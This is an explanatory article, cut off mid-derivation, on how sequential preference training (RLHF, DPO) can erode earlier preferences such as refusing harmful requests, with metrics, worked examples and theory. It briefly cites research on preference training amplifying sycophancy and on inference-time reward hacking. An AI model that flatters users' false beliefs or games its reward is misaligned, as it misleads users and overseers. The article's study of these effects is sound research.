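# Forgetting of earlier preferences when language models are aligned in sequence

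## What does it mean for a model to forget a preference?

Companies that build chat assistants start with a language model trained to predict text, then train it further on human judgements about which answers are better. This further training often happens in stages, with a separate run for each objective, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. Each stage changes the model that the previous one produced, so a later stage can weaken what an earlier one taught, though it can also preserve or strengthen it.

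A developer might first train a model to be harmless, rewarding it for declining when annotators ask for help with a bank robbery or try to provoke toxic language. The developer might later train it to be helpful, rewarding fuller answers to requests such as editing a letter or explaining a tax form. If the model's preference for harmless answers faded during this second stage, it might give a user a robbery plan where an earlier version refused. The preference might also fade only partly, so that the model still declines the blunt question but answers a reworded one, or gives a warning and then the plan. These changes would be unintended, and could happen even if no example in the helpfulness data rewarded them.

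### How a model learns a preference

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely used collection of these pairs, gathered at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each step, chose between two possible responses.

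To turn these picks into a training signal, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response *y* to a prompt *x* a hidden score *r*, and makes the probability that a person prefers one response to another depend on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the percentage.

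A reward model is a network that estimates *r*, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Developers fit it by minimising −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)) over the pairs, where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the chosen response and *y*<sub>l</sub> is the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model as a judge. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

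$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where π is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, a frozen copy from the start of the run. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one model's distribution over responses lies from another's: it is the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over responses that π generates, and it is zero when the two models agree. The number β sets the price of moving away.

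The penalty exists because a reward model is only reliable on responses like those it was trained on. If a language model's responses become too different from these, it can get high scores for answers that people dislike, or produce only a handful of high-scoring replies. The penalty may also partly protect earlier objectives if the reference model came from an earlier stage, although it was not designed to do so. But it is averaged over the prompts *D* of the current stage, so if those prompts are all about letters and tax forms, a change in the response to a question about robbery adds nothing to the penalty.

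Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about the objective above, that its best possible solution has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, take the reference model's probabilities, scale up the responses with high reward, and divide by *Z*(*x*) so that everything sums to one. Computing *Z*(*x*) would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. Solving for the reward gives *r* = β log(π\*/π<sub>ref</sub>) + β log *Z*(*x*), and *Z* depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair therefore carry the same β log *Z*(*x*), and since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between scores, the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer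 can compute directly from the language model's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training on this loss raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with the largest steps on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model imposes the KL constraint implicitly, without a KL term in the formula. At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the chosen response in every pair has a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. In sequential DPO, developers run DPO on one objective after another with nothing added to protect the earlier ones. The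 reference is commonly the model at the start of each stage, so the logarithms return to zero each time.

Many of the relevant experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) used sequential DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model with an adapter of about 84 million weights, roughly 1% of the total.

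### Why developers train in stages

A developer with all the preference data could mix it and train once, but the data tends to arrive in pieces. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly weekly as new human feedback came in. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes five successive RLHF versions, which the company trained as batches of annotation arrived.

The two halves of the Anthropic data also follow different rules. Crowdworkers picked the better response in the helpfulness half, but in the harmlessness half they were trying to break the model and picked the *more harmful* response. Bai and colleagues also point out that the helpfulness conversations get better as they go on, because each pick steers them towards the better reply, while the harmlessness conversations get worse.

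Retraining from scratch for each new dataset is expensive, which is the practical reason Bhandari and colleagues give for adding objectives one at a time. Sometimes different organisations run different stages. A company may do the safety training and release the weights, and someone else then tunes the model for their own product, quite possibly without access to the original preference data. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, call such sequences "chained" and describe them as standard practice.

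### Where the term comes from

The concern that training in sequence causes forgetting is much older than chat assistants. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) credits McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) with bringing the problem to researchers' attention. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network the seventeen sums that involve adding one, until it got all of them right, and then taught it the sums that involve adding two. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) reports the same rapid loss of well-learned material. The forgetting was originally called "catastrophic" to distinguish it from human forgetting, which is usually gradual.

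*Llama 2* describes an early case of forgetting during RLHF. For the first few versions, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one that its reward model scored highest. Meta trained the third version only on samples from the second. It improved overall but was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Meta then began to include the best samples from all earlier versions, and reported that this fixed the problem. The evidence is thin by current standards, since staff noticed the problem by reading outputs and the report gives no figures for the fix. Still, the episode shows that developers encountered the old problem of forgetting in a modern pipeline.

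### Forgetting, the alignment tax and real trade-offs

Rhyming was a skill, however, and no stage of Llama 2's training had rhyming as its objective. Losing a skill differs from losing a preference, and a loss of general ability through alignment training is usually called the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines this tax as the pre-trained model's score on a general evaluation suite minus the same model's score after safety training. Forgetting of a preference is measured by testing for the preference itself and comparing the result with the model's result at the end of the stage that trained that preference. A helpfulness stage, for example, might make a model less safe by weakening its refusals, even as its exam scores rise.

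Researchers disagree about whether aligning a model must reduce its other abilities, a loss called the alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after RLHF, and includes the word "inevitably" in its definition of the tax. That word is too strong, because Bai and colleagues found severe losses only in their smaller models. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF on tests without worked examples, and as well as before on tests with a few. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming a loss. Bai and colleagues also warn that work on small models alone could mislead anyone who extrapolates to larger ones. This warning applies to research on forgotten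 preferences too, since most of the direct evidence comes from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes a different distinction, in which catastrophic forgetting destroys information in the weights and the alignment tax only suppresses it. The evidence is less clear-cut. French describes networks from the early literature that seemed to have lost everything but relearned the old material very quickly, which suggests that much of it was still there. Other networks did not relearn quickly. Knowing what caused a loss is therefore not enough to tell whether the information is gone.

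A real trade-off differs from forgetting because no model could fully satisfy both objectives, whatever the order of training. Suppose that, for the same pair of responses, harmlessness annotators prefer a refusal and helpfulness annotators prefer an answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two preference probabilities must add up to one, so a model that gives the refusal 90% can give the answer only 10%, and more training cannot change that. The robbery and tax form requests do not conflict in this way, since one model can refuse the first and answer the second. The hard conflicts arise when both kinds of annotator would have preferences about the same request.

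Studies differ on how common these conflicts are. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model (their term for a reward model) trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other, so the two seem directly opposed. Yet models trained on a mixture of both datasets learned to judge both, and larger models did so more easily. *Safe RLHF* (2023) argues that the two qualities conflict in most scenarios and that a single mixed objective is unreliable. Its method has annotators judge them separately, then balances them with an adjustable weight. Meta also kept separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, partly because the tension between the two might make it harder for a single model to judge both.

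The most detailed recent evidence comes from Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 reward models on the Anthropic data, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both at once. The mixed models often did worse than the specialists. On one set of adversarial pairs, where the worse response looks superficially helpful, the harmlessness models chose correctly 74% of the time, the helpfulness models 23% and the mixed models 21%. The mixed models thus showed none of the benefit of harmlessness training on those pairs. This is not sequential forgetting, because the mixed models had no earlier training stage to forget. These were also small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and given what Bai and colleagues saw at larger sizes, some of the shortfall may reflect limited capacity rather than a conflict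 that would affect every model.

Joint training is a useful control. If a model does well on both objectives when it learns them together but loses one when it learns them in sequence, then training in sequence caused the loss, and a better procedure could in principle recover it. If the jointly trained model also falls short, forgetting is at most part of the explanation.

The outcome for an earlier preference depends on its strength at three moments: before any training on it, at the end of its own stage, and after the later stage. In near-complete loss, it falls back to about where it started, as the addition sums did. In partial degradation, it weakens but stays above that starting level. In stability, it stays about as strong as it was at the end of its own stage, and in positive transfer, the later stage makes it stronger. These labels describe averages over many preference pairs. Bhandari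 and colleagues, who compared four preference settings, caution that an average can hide pairs that moved in opposite directions.

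## How is the loss of an earlier preference measured?

Researchers can test whether a model still has an earlier preference by computing how likely it is to produce each response in a preference pair from a dataset, or by having it write its own answer and judging that answer. The first method needs no judge and gives the same result every time.

### Reward margin and relative preference accuracy

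A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability that depends on the tokens before it. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-probability of a whole response. For any model π, the gap between the two responses in a pair is

$$\Delta_{\pi} = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

and the reward margin is how far this gap has moved from the reference model's gap:

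$$r = \beta\,(\Delta_{\theta} - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here Δ<sub>θ</sub> is the value for the model under test. DPO increases this same quantity during training. Bhandari and colleagues set β to 0.3, so a margin of 0.3 means the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.

Relative preference accuracy counts the pairs with a positive margin and gives half credit for ties:

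$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[r_i > 0] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[r_i = 0]\Big)$$

With the half credit, an unchanged model scores exactly 50%.

Because the margin is relative to the reference model, it can be positive even when the trained model still favours the rejected response. This happens if, for example, the reference model makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one and training cuts this to ten times. The pair then counts as a success. A stricter measure, ranking accuracy, counts only the pairs where the chosen response is at least as likely as the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that most preference-tuned models had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. Zephyr 7B DPO, an openly available chat model, scored 42% on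 one of them.

DPO's own target explains a little of this. If a share α of raters prefer the chosen response, a perfectly trained model π\* satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With 80% agreement and β at 0.3, the last factor is about 100. If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than that, even perfect training leaves the pair in the wrong order. But Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would typically lead the models they examined to put more than 90% of pairs in the right order, so most of the shortfall comes from training that stops well short of its target. A relative preference accuracy of 67% therefore means that the model has moved towards the chosen response in 67% of pairs, not that it prefers the chosen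 response in 67% of them.

### Why evaluation needs one fixed reference

Because the training reference in sequential DPO changes at every stage, evaluating against it would move the zero point each time.

For one harmlessness pair, with β = 1, the gap Δ might be −1 in the base model, 3 after the harmlessness stage and 2 after the helpfulness stage. Measured against the base model, the margin is 4 after the first stage and 3 after the second, so the preference has kept three quarters of its gain. Measured against the model at the start of each stage, the margin is 4 and then −1. Someone who saw only those two numbers could easily mistake the −1 for a fall below the preference's original level.

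With margins, the mistake is easy to correct by adding them across stages. This doesn't work with accuracies, because they record only the sign of each margin. Bhandari and colleagues therefore compare every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the same base model, which puts all the stages on one scale.

Their base model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already aligned. Zero on their scale means a model is as harmless as this base model, and a model can also become less harmless than that.

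### Correcting for length

Every extra token lowers the total log-probability of a response, so long responses have low totals even when each word is a natural choice. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and the rejected one has 60 tokens with an average of −1.2. The totals are −100 and −72, so the rejected response scores much higher, even though the chosen one has the higher average per token.

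To study individual pairs, Bhandari and colleagues use a length-normalised margin, the difference between the two averages:

$$m_i = \overline{\log \pi_{\theta}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i) - \overline{\log \pi_{\theta}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)$$

In the example, the margin is +0.2, calculated without a reference model. The change in a pair is *m*<sub>i</sub> after the first stage minus *m*<sub>i</sub> after the second, so here a *positive* number means a loss. The drawback of normalising is that models don't generate text according to average token probabilities. Chen and colleagues warn that a ranking based on these averages may mean little in practice, and they report it both with and without normalising.

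The paper by Bhandari and colleagues defines its reward margins inconsistently. The formulas use whole-response log-probabilities, while an appendix describes per-token averages. The reported margins fit only the formulas. The largest is 16.9, which at β = 0.3 requires the log-probability gap to shift by about 56. That shift is modest per token when spread over a few hundred tokens, but it isn't credible as a per-token average. Margins based on totals tend to be larger for longer responses, so comparing them within one dataset is safer than comparing them between datasets.

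### When the average and the accuracy disagree

Mean margin and relative preference accuracy can move in opposite directions. Here are four pairs from an earlier objective, before and after a later stage:

| Pair | Margin after its own stage | Margin after the later stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Mean margin** | **0.5** | **1.0** |
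| **Relative preference accuracy** | **100%** | **50%** |

The mean margin doubled because of one pair, while the margins of the other three fell. The median would have shown this, since it fell from 0.5 to 0.1. Bhandari and colleagues saw the same kind of disagreement between mean and accuracy in one of their eight runs and relied on accuracy. Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the size of the margins. If all four had shrunk from 4.0 to 0.1, it would have stayed at 100%.

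To find out which pairs change, the same researchers sort them by their length-normalised margin after the first stage, split them into four equal groups and average the change in each group. This can show whether a later stage mostly affects strong preferences or weak ones. But the first-stage margin is used both to sort the pairs and to calculate the change. Some pairs land in the top group partly through luck in that training run, and their margins will tend to fall whatever comes next. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much this matters, but the paper lists only one seed.

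### Scores for longer sequences

With more than two stages, researchers usually test every objective after every stage and arrange the scores in a grid. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, write *m*<sub>i,j</sub> for the score on task *j* after training on task *i*, and use three standard summaries for a sequence of *N* tasks:

$$\mathrm{Last} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_{N,i} \qquad \mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\big(m_{N,i} - m_{i,i}\big)$$

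$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} m_{k,i}$$

Last is the average score at the end of all training. Backward transfer (BWT) compares each earlier task's final score with its score at the end of its own stage. Average Performance (AP) takes the mean over all tasks seen so far, after every stage, and then averages those means. Suppose a developer trains a model on three objectives and gets these scores:

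| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 80 | – | – |
| After stage 2 | 60 | 70 | – |
| After stage 3 | 70 | 66 | 74 |

Last is (70 + 66 + 74) / 3 = 70. Harmlessness ends 10 points below its score after its own stage and helpfulness ends 4 points below, so BWT is (−10 − 4) / 2 = −7. The means after the three stages are 80, 65 and 70, so AP is about 71.7. Harmlessness fell by 20 points in the second stage and then recovered half of the loss, but BWT reflects only the final scores. Only AP takes that dip into account, which matters if a company releases the model after stage 2, when its mean score is lowest.

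A model that never learned much can also score well on BWT, since it had little to forget. Of the eight methods that Li and colleagues compared, the one with the best average BWT also had the lowest final score. BWT is therefore best read alongside Last.

### Counting what was lost and gained

All three summaries start from average scores, and an average can stay still while a model loses some answers and gains others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that this is a serious problem for knowledge, because remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They give a model the same multiple-choice questions before and after a training stage and count the answers that flip:

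$$F = \frac{\text{right before, wrong after}}{\text{all questions}} \qquad BT = \frac{\text{wrong before, right after}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Backward transfer (*BT*) here measures only gains, so unlike BWT it can't be negative. The change in accuracy is *BT* − *F*, where *F* measures losses. A fall of 10 points could therefore mean a loss of 10 points and no gain, or a loss of 25 points and a gain of 15.

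Some flips are only luck, because a model that doesn't know an answer may guess right the first time and wrong the second. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks evenly among the *k* options. For every lucky guess there should then be *k* − 1 unlucky ones, so the share of lucky answers is the error rate divided by *k* − 1. With *a* for accuracy, the expected share of accidental losses is

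$$F_{\mathrm{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\mathrm{before}}}{k-1}\,(1 - a_{\mathrm{after}})$$

and the corrected figure is *F* − *F*<sub>chance</sub>, or zero if that is negative. The paper illustrates this with accuracy falling from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, with raw forgetting of 10%, and gives a corrected figure of about 6%. Its own formula gives 8%: lucky answers make up 0.20 / 3 = 6.7% of the total, 30% of those is 2%, and 10% minus 2% is 8%. The version that Harmon and colleagues published in 2026 repeats the 6%. This looks like a slip in the example, and doesn't affect the formula.

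The formula can also subtract too little, which is a bigger concern. A model that knows the same 73.3% of the answers before and after training, and guesses the rest, has forgotten nothing. It scores 80% each time, and about 5% of all questions go from right to wrong by luck. The formula removes only 1.3%, because it spreads the later errors evenly over all questions, when they fall only on the ones the model never knew. The other 3.7% is counted as forgetting. So even on the paper's own assumptions, some of its reported losses may still come from guessing.

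Harmon and colleagues tested almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 public benchmarks. Most models' overall losses were below 10%, less than the 10% to 20% they describe as moderate. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused losses of 6.7% to 13.0%, and larger models generally forgot less. Training on worked reasoning often greatly improved performance in mathematics and logic. Merging the weights from before and after training did not reliably reduce the losses. The smallest loss was 1.3%, in a 32-billion-parameter model, apparently because its training had barely changed it. The largest was 28.8%, in an 8-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics.

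Counting flips also revealed changes that accuracy had hidden. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained further on code, 7.6% of its answers went from right to wrong and 6.2% went from wrong to right, so its average accuracy barely changed.

These results concern knowledge, so they don't show that preferences survive equally well. The study includes safety and truthfulness questions for some models, but picking the safest option from a list is different from answering a dangerous request safely. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. Models trained on code seemed to forget a lot when given ordinary chat prompts, partly because they put their answers inside program code, but much less when the prompt included a few worked examples.

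Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) designed a set of tests called *CapTrack* to separate these possibilities. It measures separately what a model can do, how it behaves by default, and whether it follows a required format. They found that models of up to 80 billion parameters lost knowledge and also changed markedly in their default behaviour. Preference training caused less change than instruction tuning and sometimes recovered lost abilities. Because default behaviour is closer than knowledge to what a preference stage teaches, a test of knowledge alone could miss much of the damage.

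### Judging what the model writes

Scoring fixed pairs has a similar limitation, because each pair covers only two of the texts the model could write. Suppose a user asks for a robbery plan and the model has only three possible responses: the refusal marked as chosen in the dataset, the plan marked as rejected, and a second plan that isn't in the dataset.

| | Before the later stage | After the later stage |
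|---|---|---|
| Refusal (chosen) | 60% | 12% |
| First plan (rejected) | 10% | 1% |
| Second plan (not in the dataset) | 30% | 87% |

The refusal was six times as likely as the rejected plan and is now twelve times as likely, so the reward margin has gone up. But the model now supplies a plan 88% of the time, up from 40%. Real models spread their probability over far more responses, but the arithmetic is the same. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) makes the point about DPO in general that the loss can improve while the model's actual answers get worse, if probability moves to bad responses that the data doesn't cover. Conversely, a model's ranking of two texts can change without any visible effect if it would never write either.

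The usual measure of written answers is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. *AMaPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, uses ranking accuracy to follow training because computing win rates repeatedly takes a lot of resources. However, Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together while a model is close to its reference, but move in opposite directions once it has moved too far away. Several stages of training may well take a model further from the base than one stage would, so ranking accuracy on fixed pairs could be least informative in long sequences, where forgetting is of most interest.

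Automatic text comparison is an inexpensive way to evaluate what a model writes. BLEU-4 measures how many word sequences, up to four words long, an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps. A falling score shows that the model's wording has drifted from the reference, which can be useful to know when there is one correct phrasing. But these scores are a poor guide to whether a model still refuses, because "I can help you with that" shares most of its words with "I can't help you with that", while a good refusal in different words may share almost none.

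A language model used as a judge can detect a reworded refusal. Li and colleagues used BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and a DeepSeek judge with separate instructions for each of their six tasks. The measures sometimes gave very different results. One method had a backward transfer (BWT) of −1.9 by ROUGE-L and −18.3 by the judge. They also report the average of all three measures, which hides these differences.

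Chen and colleagues cite studies in which model judges showed various biases and failed to notice when an answer didn't follow its instructions. Human judges remain the standard for comparison, though they are expensive and their verdicts depend on who is hired. A constant bias matters less when measuring forgetting than when ranking models, because it affects the scores before and after a stage equally and largely cancels out. But it doesn't cancel out if the later stage changes the feature the judge is biased about. For example, if a judge favours long answers and a helpfulness stage makes answers longer, the harmlessness score could hold steady while the model becomes less safe.

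## Does theory say that a later stage must erode an earlier one?

Theory doesn't say that a later stage must erode an earlier one. If training worked perfectly, a later stage would weaken an earlier preference only when the two objectives tended to favour different responses to the same prompts, and training on both at once would weaken it just as much. Real training is imperfect in several ways, and one theorem shows that sequential training can then reach a worse compromise between the objectives than joint training, however long the sequential training runs.

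### Two perfect stages

The ideal assumes that the model can assign any probabilities to the responses to each prompt, independently of other prompts, that the developer knows the exact reward of every response, and that each training run continues until it reaches the best possible solution.

The best solution to a stage with a KL penalty is the reference model reweighted by exp(*r*/β), the formula behind DPO. To see why, solve that formula for *r* and put the result into the training objective. For any candidate model μ this gives

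$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate. The second is zero when μ equals π\* and negative otherwise. So π\* is the only optimum, and any other model scores lower by exactly β times its KL divergence from π\*. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a similar proof.

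Now run two stages with the same β. The base model π<sub>0</sub> is the reference for the first stage, and the model that comes out of it is the reference for the second:

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r_1/\beta} \qquad\qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r_2/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{(r_1+r_2)/\beta}$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to" and omits the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The order of the two stages doesn't matter, because their rewards add in the exponent. A single joint run on *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub>, starting from the base model, would give the same result. If the second stage reduces performance on the first objective, joint training would have reduced it equally, so the loss is a trade-off between the objectives rather than forgetting.

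The joint run has to use the sum of the rewards. Training on their average with the same β halves the exponent, so the model stays closer to the base. The two stages also need the same β. If their β values differ, the exponent becomes *r*<sub>1</sub>/β<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub>/β<sub>2</sub>, and halving β in the second stage doubles the weight of the second objective.

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) published this result for a slightly different setting in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*. They wanted the most helpful model whose average safety score stays above a threshold. They proved that a developer can get this model by training for helpfulness first and then for safety, with β/λ in place of β in the second stage, where λ is the weight that the threshold puts on safety. The order can also be reversed. The result depends on the usual KL penalty,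 which produces exponentials, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Other ways of penalising distance from the reference model don't have this property. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derive the same two-stage formula in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, as a special case of a method that adds the earlier reward to the later stage.

Wachi and colleagues also tried both orders on a 7-billion-parameter model, using DPO for each stage. GPT-4 compared the resulting models' answers with those of the starting model, on 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 adversarial ones for safety. The two orders gave broadly comparable models, as the theory predicts, but there were gaps, most clearly in a run that trained for safety first and then for helpfulness with a second-stage β of 0.01. The researchers had no definitive explanation, but suspected that the model had too little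 capacity or that DPO had not fully converged.

There may be a simpler explanation. The theory predicts a match only if each objective keeps the same β in both orders. When helpfulness came first, its β was always 0.1, so the run that stood out had no exact counterpart in the other order. The experiment is therefore a loose test of the theory.

### When the second reward pulls against the first

The formula for π<sub>2</sub> gives the end result, but not whether the first objective gains or loses on the way there. To find out, let the second reward enter gradually, with a weight *t* that rises from 0 to 1:

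$$\pi_t \propto \pi_1\, e^{t\,r_2/\beta}$$

The derivative of log π<sub>t</sub> with respect to *t* is (*r*<sub>2</sub> − E<sub>t</sub>[*r*<sub>2</sub>])/β, where E<sub>t</sub> is the average over responses from π<sub>t</sub>. A response therefore gains probability when its second reward is above the current average, and loses probability when it is below. The average first reward changes at the rate

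$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[r_1] = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[r_1\,(r_2 - \mathbb{E}_t[r_2])\big] = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_t(r_1, r_2)$$

The covariance is positive if responses that do well on one reward tend to do well on the other, negative if they tend to do badly, and zero if there is no linear relation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this rule for any measurable behaviour, while studying why preference training can make a model agree with users' false beliefs. (Their β is 1/β here.) The rule applies to each prompt separately, and the overall change is the average across prompts.

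In this example, β = 1 and a user asks for a robbery plan. The base model has four equally likely responses: a curt refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a brief plan and a detailed plan. The first stage rewards harmlessness, so *r*<sub>1</sub> is 1 for both refusals and 0 for both plans. This multiplies the weight of each refusal by *e*, and the average of *r*<sub>1</sub>, which is also the chance of a refusal, rises from 0.5 to 0.731. The next table shows four possible second stages, with the rewards listed in the same order as the responses.

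| What the second stage rewards | *r*<sub>2</sub> | Covariance at its start | Chance of a refusal at its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a plan | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −0.197 | 0.500 |
| Anything but a curt refusal | (0, 1, 1, 1) | −0.098 | 0.650 |
| Brevity | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.731 |
| Refusing | (1, 1, 0, 0) | +0.197 | 0.881 |

The first row shows a complete loss, since the chance of a refusal falls back to its starting value. The third row shows stability, and the fourth shows positive transfer.

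The second row shows partial degradation and may be the most realistic. The raters in that stage like the refusal with an explanation as much as either plan, but they rate the curt refusal lower, so some of its probability goes to the plans.

If the second stage in the first row used a β of 0.5, the chance of a refusal would drop to 0.269, well below the base model's 0.5. A strong enough second stage can therefore cause a severe loss even if the training is perfect.

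The covariance can also change sign along the way. Suppose the second-stage raters give both refusals 2 points, the brief plan 0 and the detailed plan 3. The covariance starts out positive because the brief plan is losing probability, and the chance of a refusal rises from 0.731 to 0.742 about a quarter of the way through. The detailed plan then becomes likely enough to make the covariance negative, and the chance of a refusal falls to 0.656.

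Shapira and colleagues show that this happens because the total change in a behaviour depends on its covariance with exp(*r*/β) rather than with *r* itself. The exponential gives extra weight to the highest-scoring responses, so a rare response with a very high reward can reverse the direction of the change. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which at most one such reversal can occur as training optimises a substitute for the true reward more strongly.

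Shapira and colleagues also show that the change in a behaviour that is either present or absent, such as refusing, is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the starting model shows the behaviour. A model that is already close to certain therefore hardly changes. For example, a model that starts out refusing 99% of the time, instead of 73.1%, still refuses 97.3% of the time after the second stage from the first row of the table. The reward margin of a refusal over a plan drops by exactly 1 in both models, even though, judged by their answers, only the model that started at 73.1% loses its preference.

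### Two predictions

The ideal case makes two predictions that researchers can check on real models. The first is that side effects on reward margins add up across stages. Measured against the base model, the margin of any pair after both stages is

$$\big[r_1(x,y_w) - r_1(x,y_l)\big] + \big[r_2(x,y_w) - r_2(x,y_l)\big]$$

The second bracket doesn't depend on whether the first stage took place. If helpfulness training alone lowers the mean margin on harmlessness pairs by 0.4, it should lower the margin by the same amount after a harmlessness stage. Bhandari and colleagues trained each pair of objectives in both orders, so their results allow this test.

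The prediction covers only margins, and the stages' effects on other measures don't add up in this way. In the example, the stage that penalises curt refusals lowers the chance of a refusal by 0.094 when it starts from the base model, but by 0.081 when it follows the harmlessness stage.

The second prediction, that objectives with no prompts in common don't affect each other, fails. It follows from the theory because the covariance rule compares responses to the same prompt, and training can change an ideal model's answers to questions about tax forms without changing its answers about robberies. Bhandari and colleagues found that training on either the helpfulness or the harmlessness half of the Anthropic data shifted the margins on the other, even though the two halves share less than 1% of their prompts.

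### What breaks the ideal

The main reason for this failure is that a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. The simplest model with this feature makes the probability of a response proportional to exp(θ·φ), where θ is a list of adjustable weights and φ is a fixed list of numbers that describes the prompt and response. The reward margin of a pair is then

$$\beta\,(\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\cdot(\phi_w - \phi_l)$$

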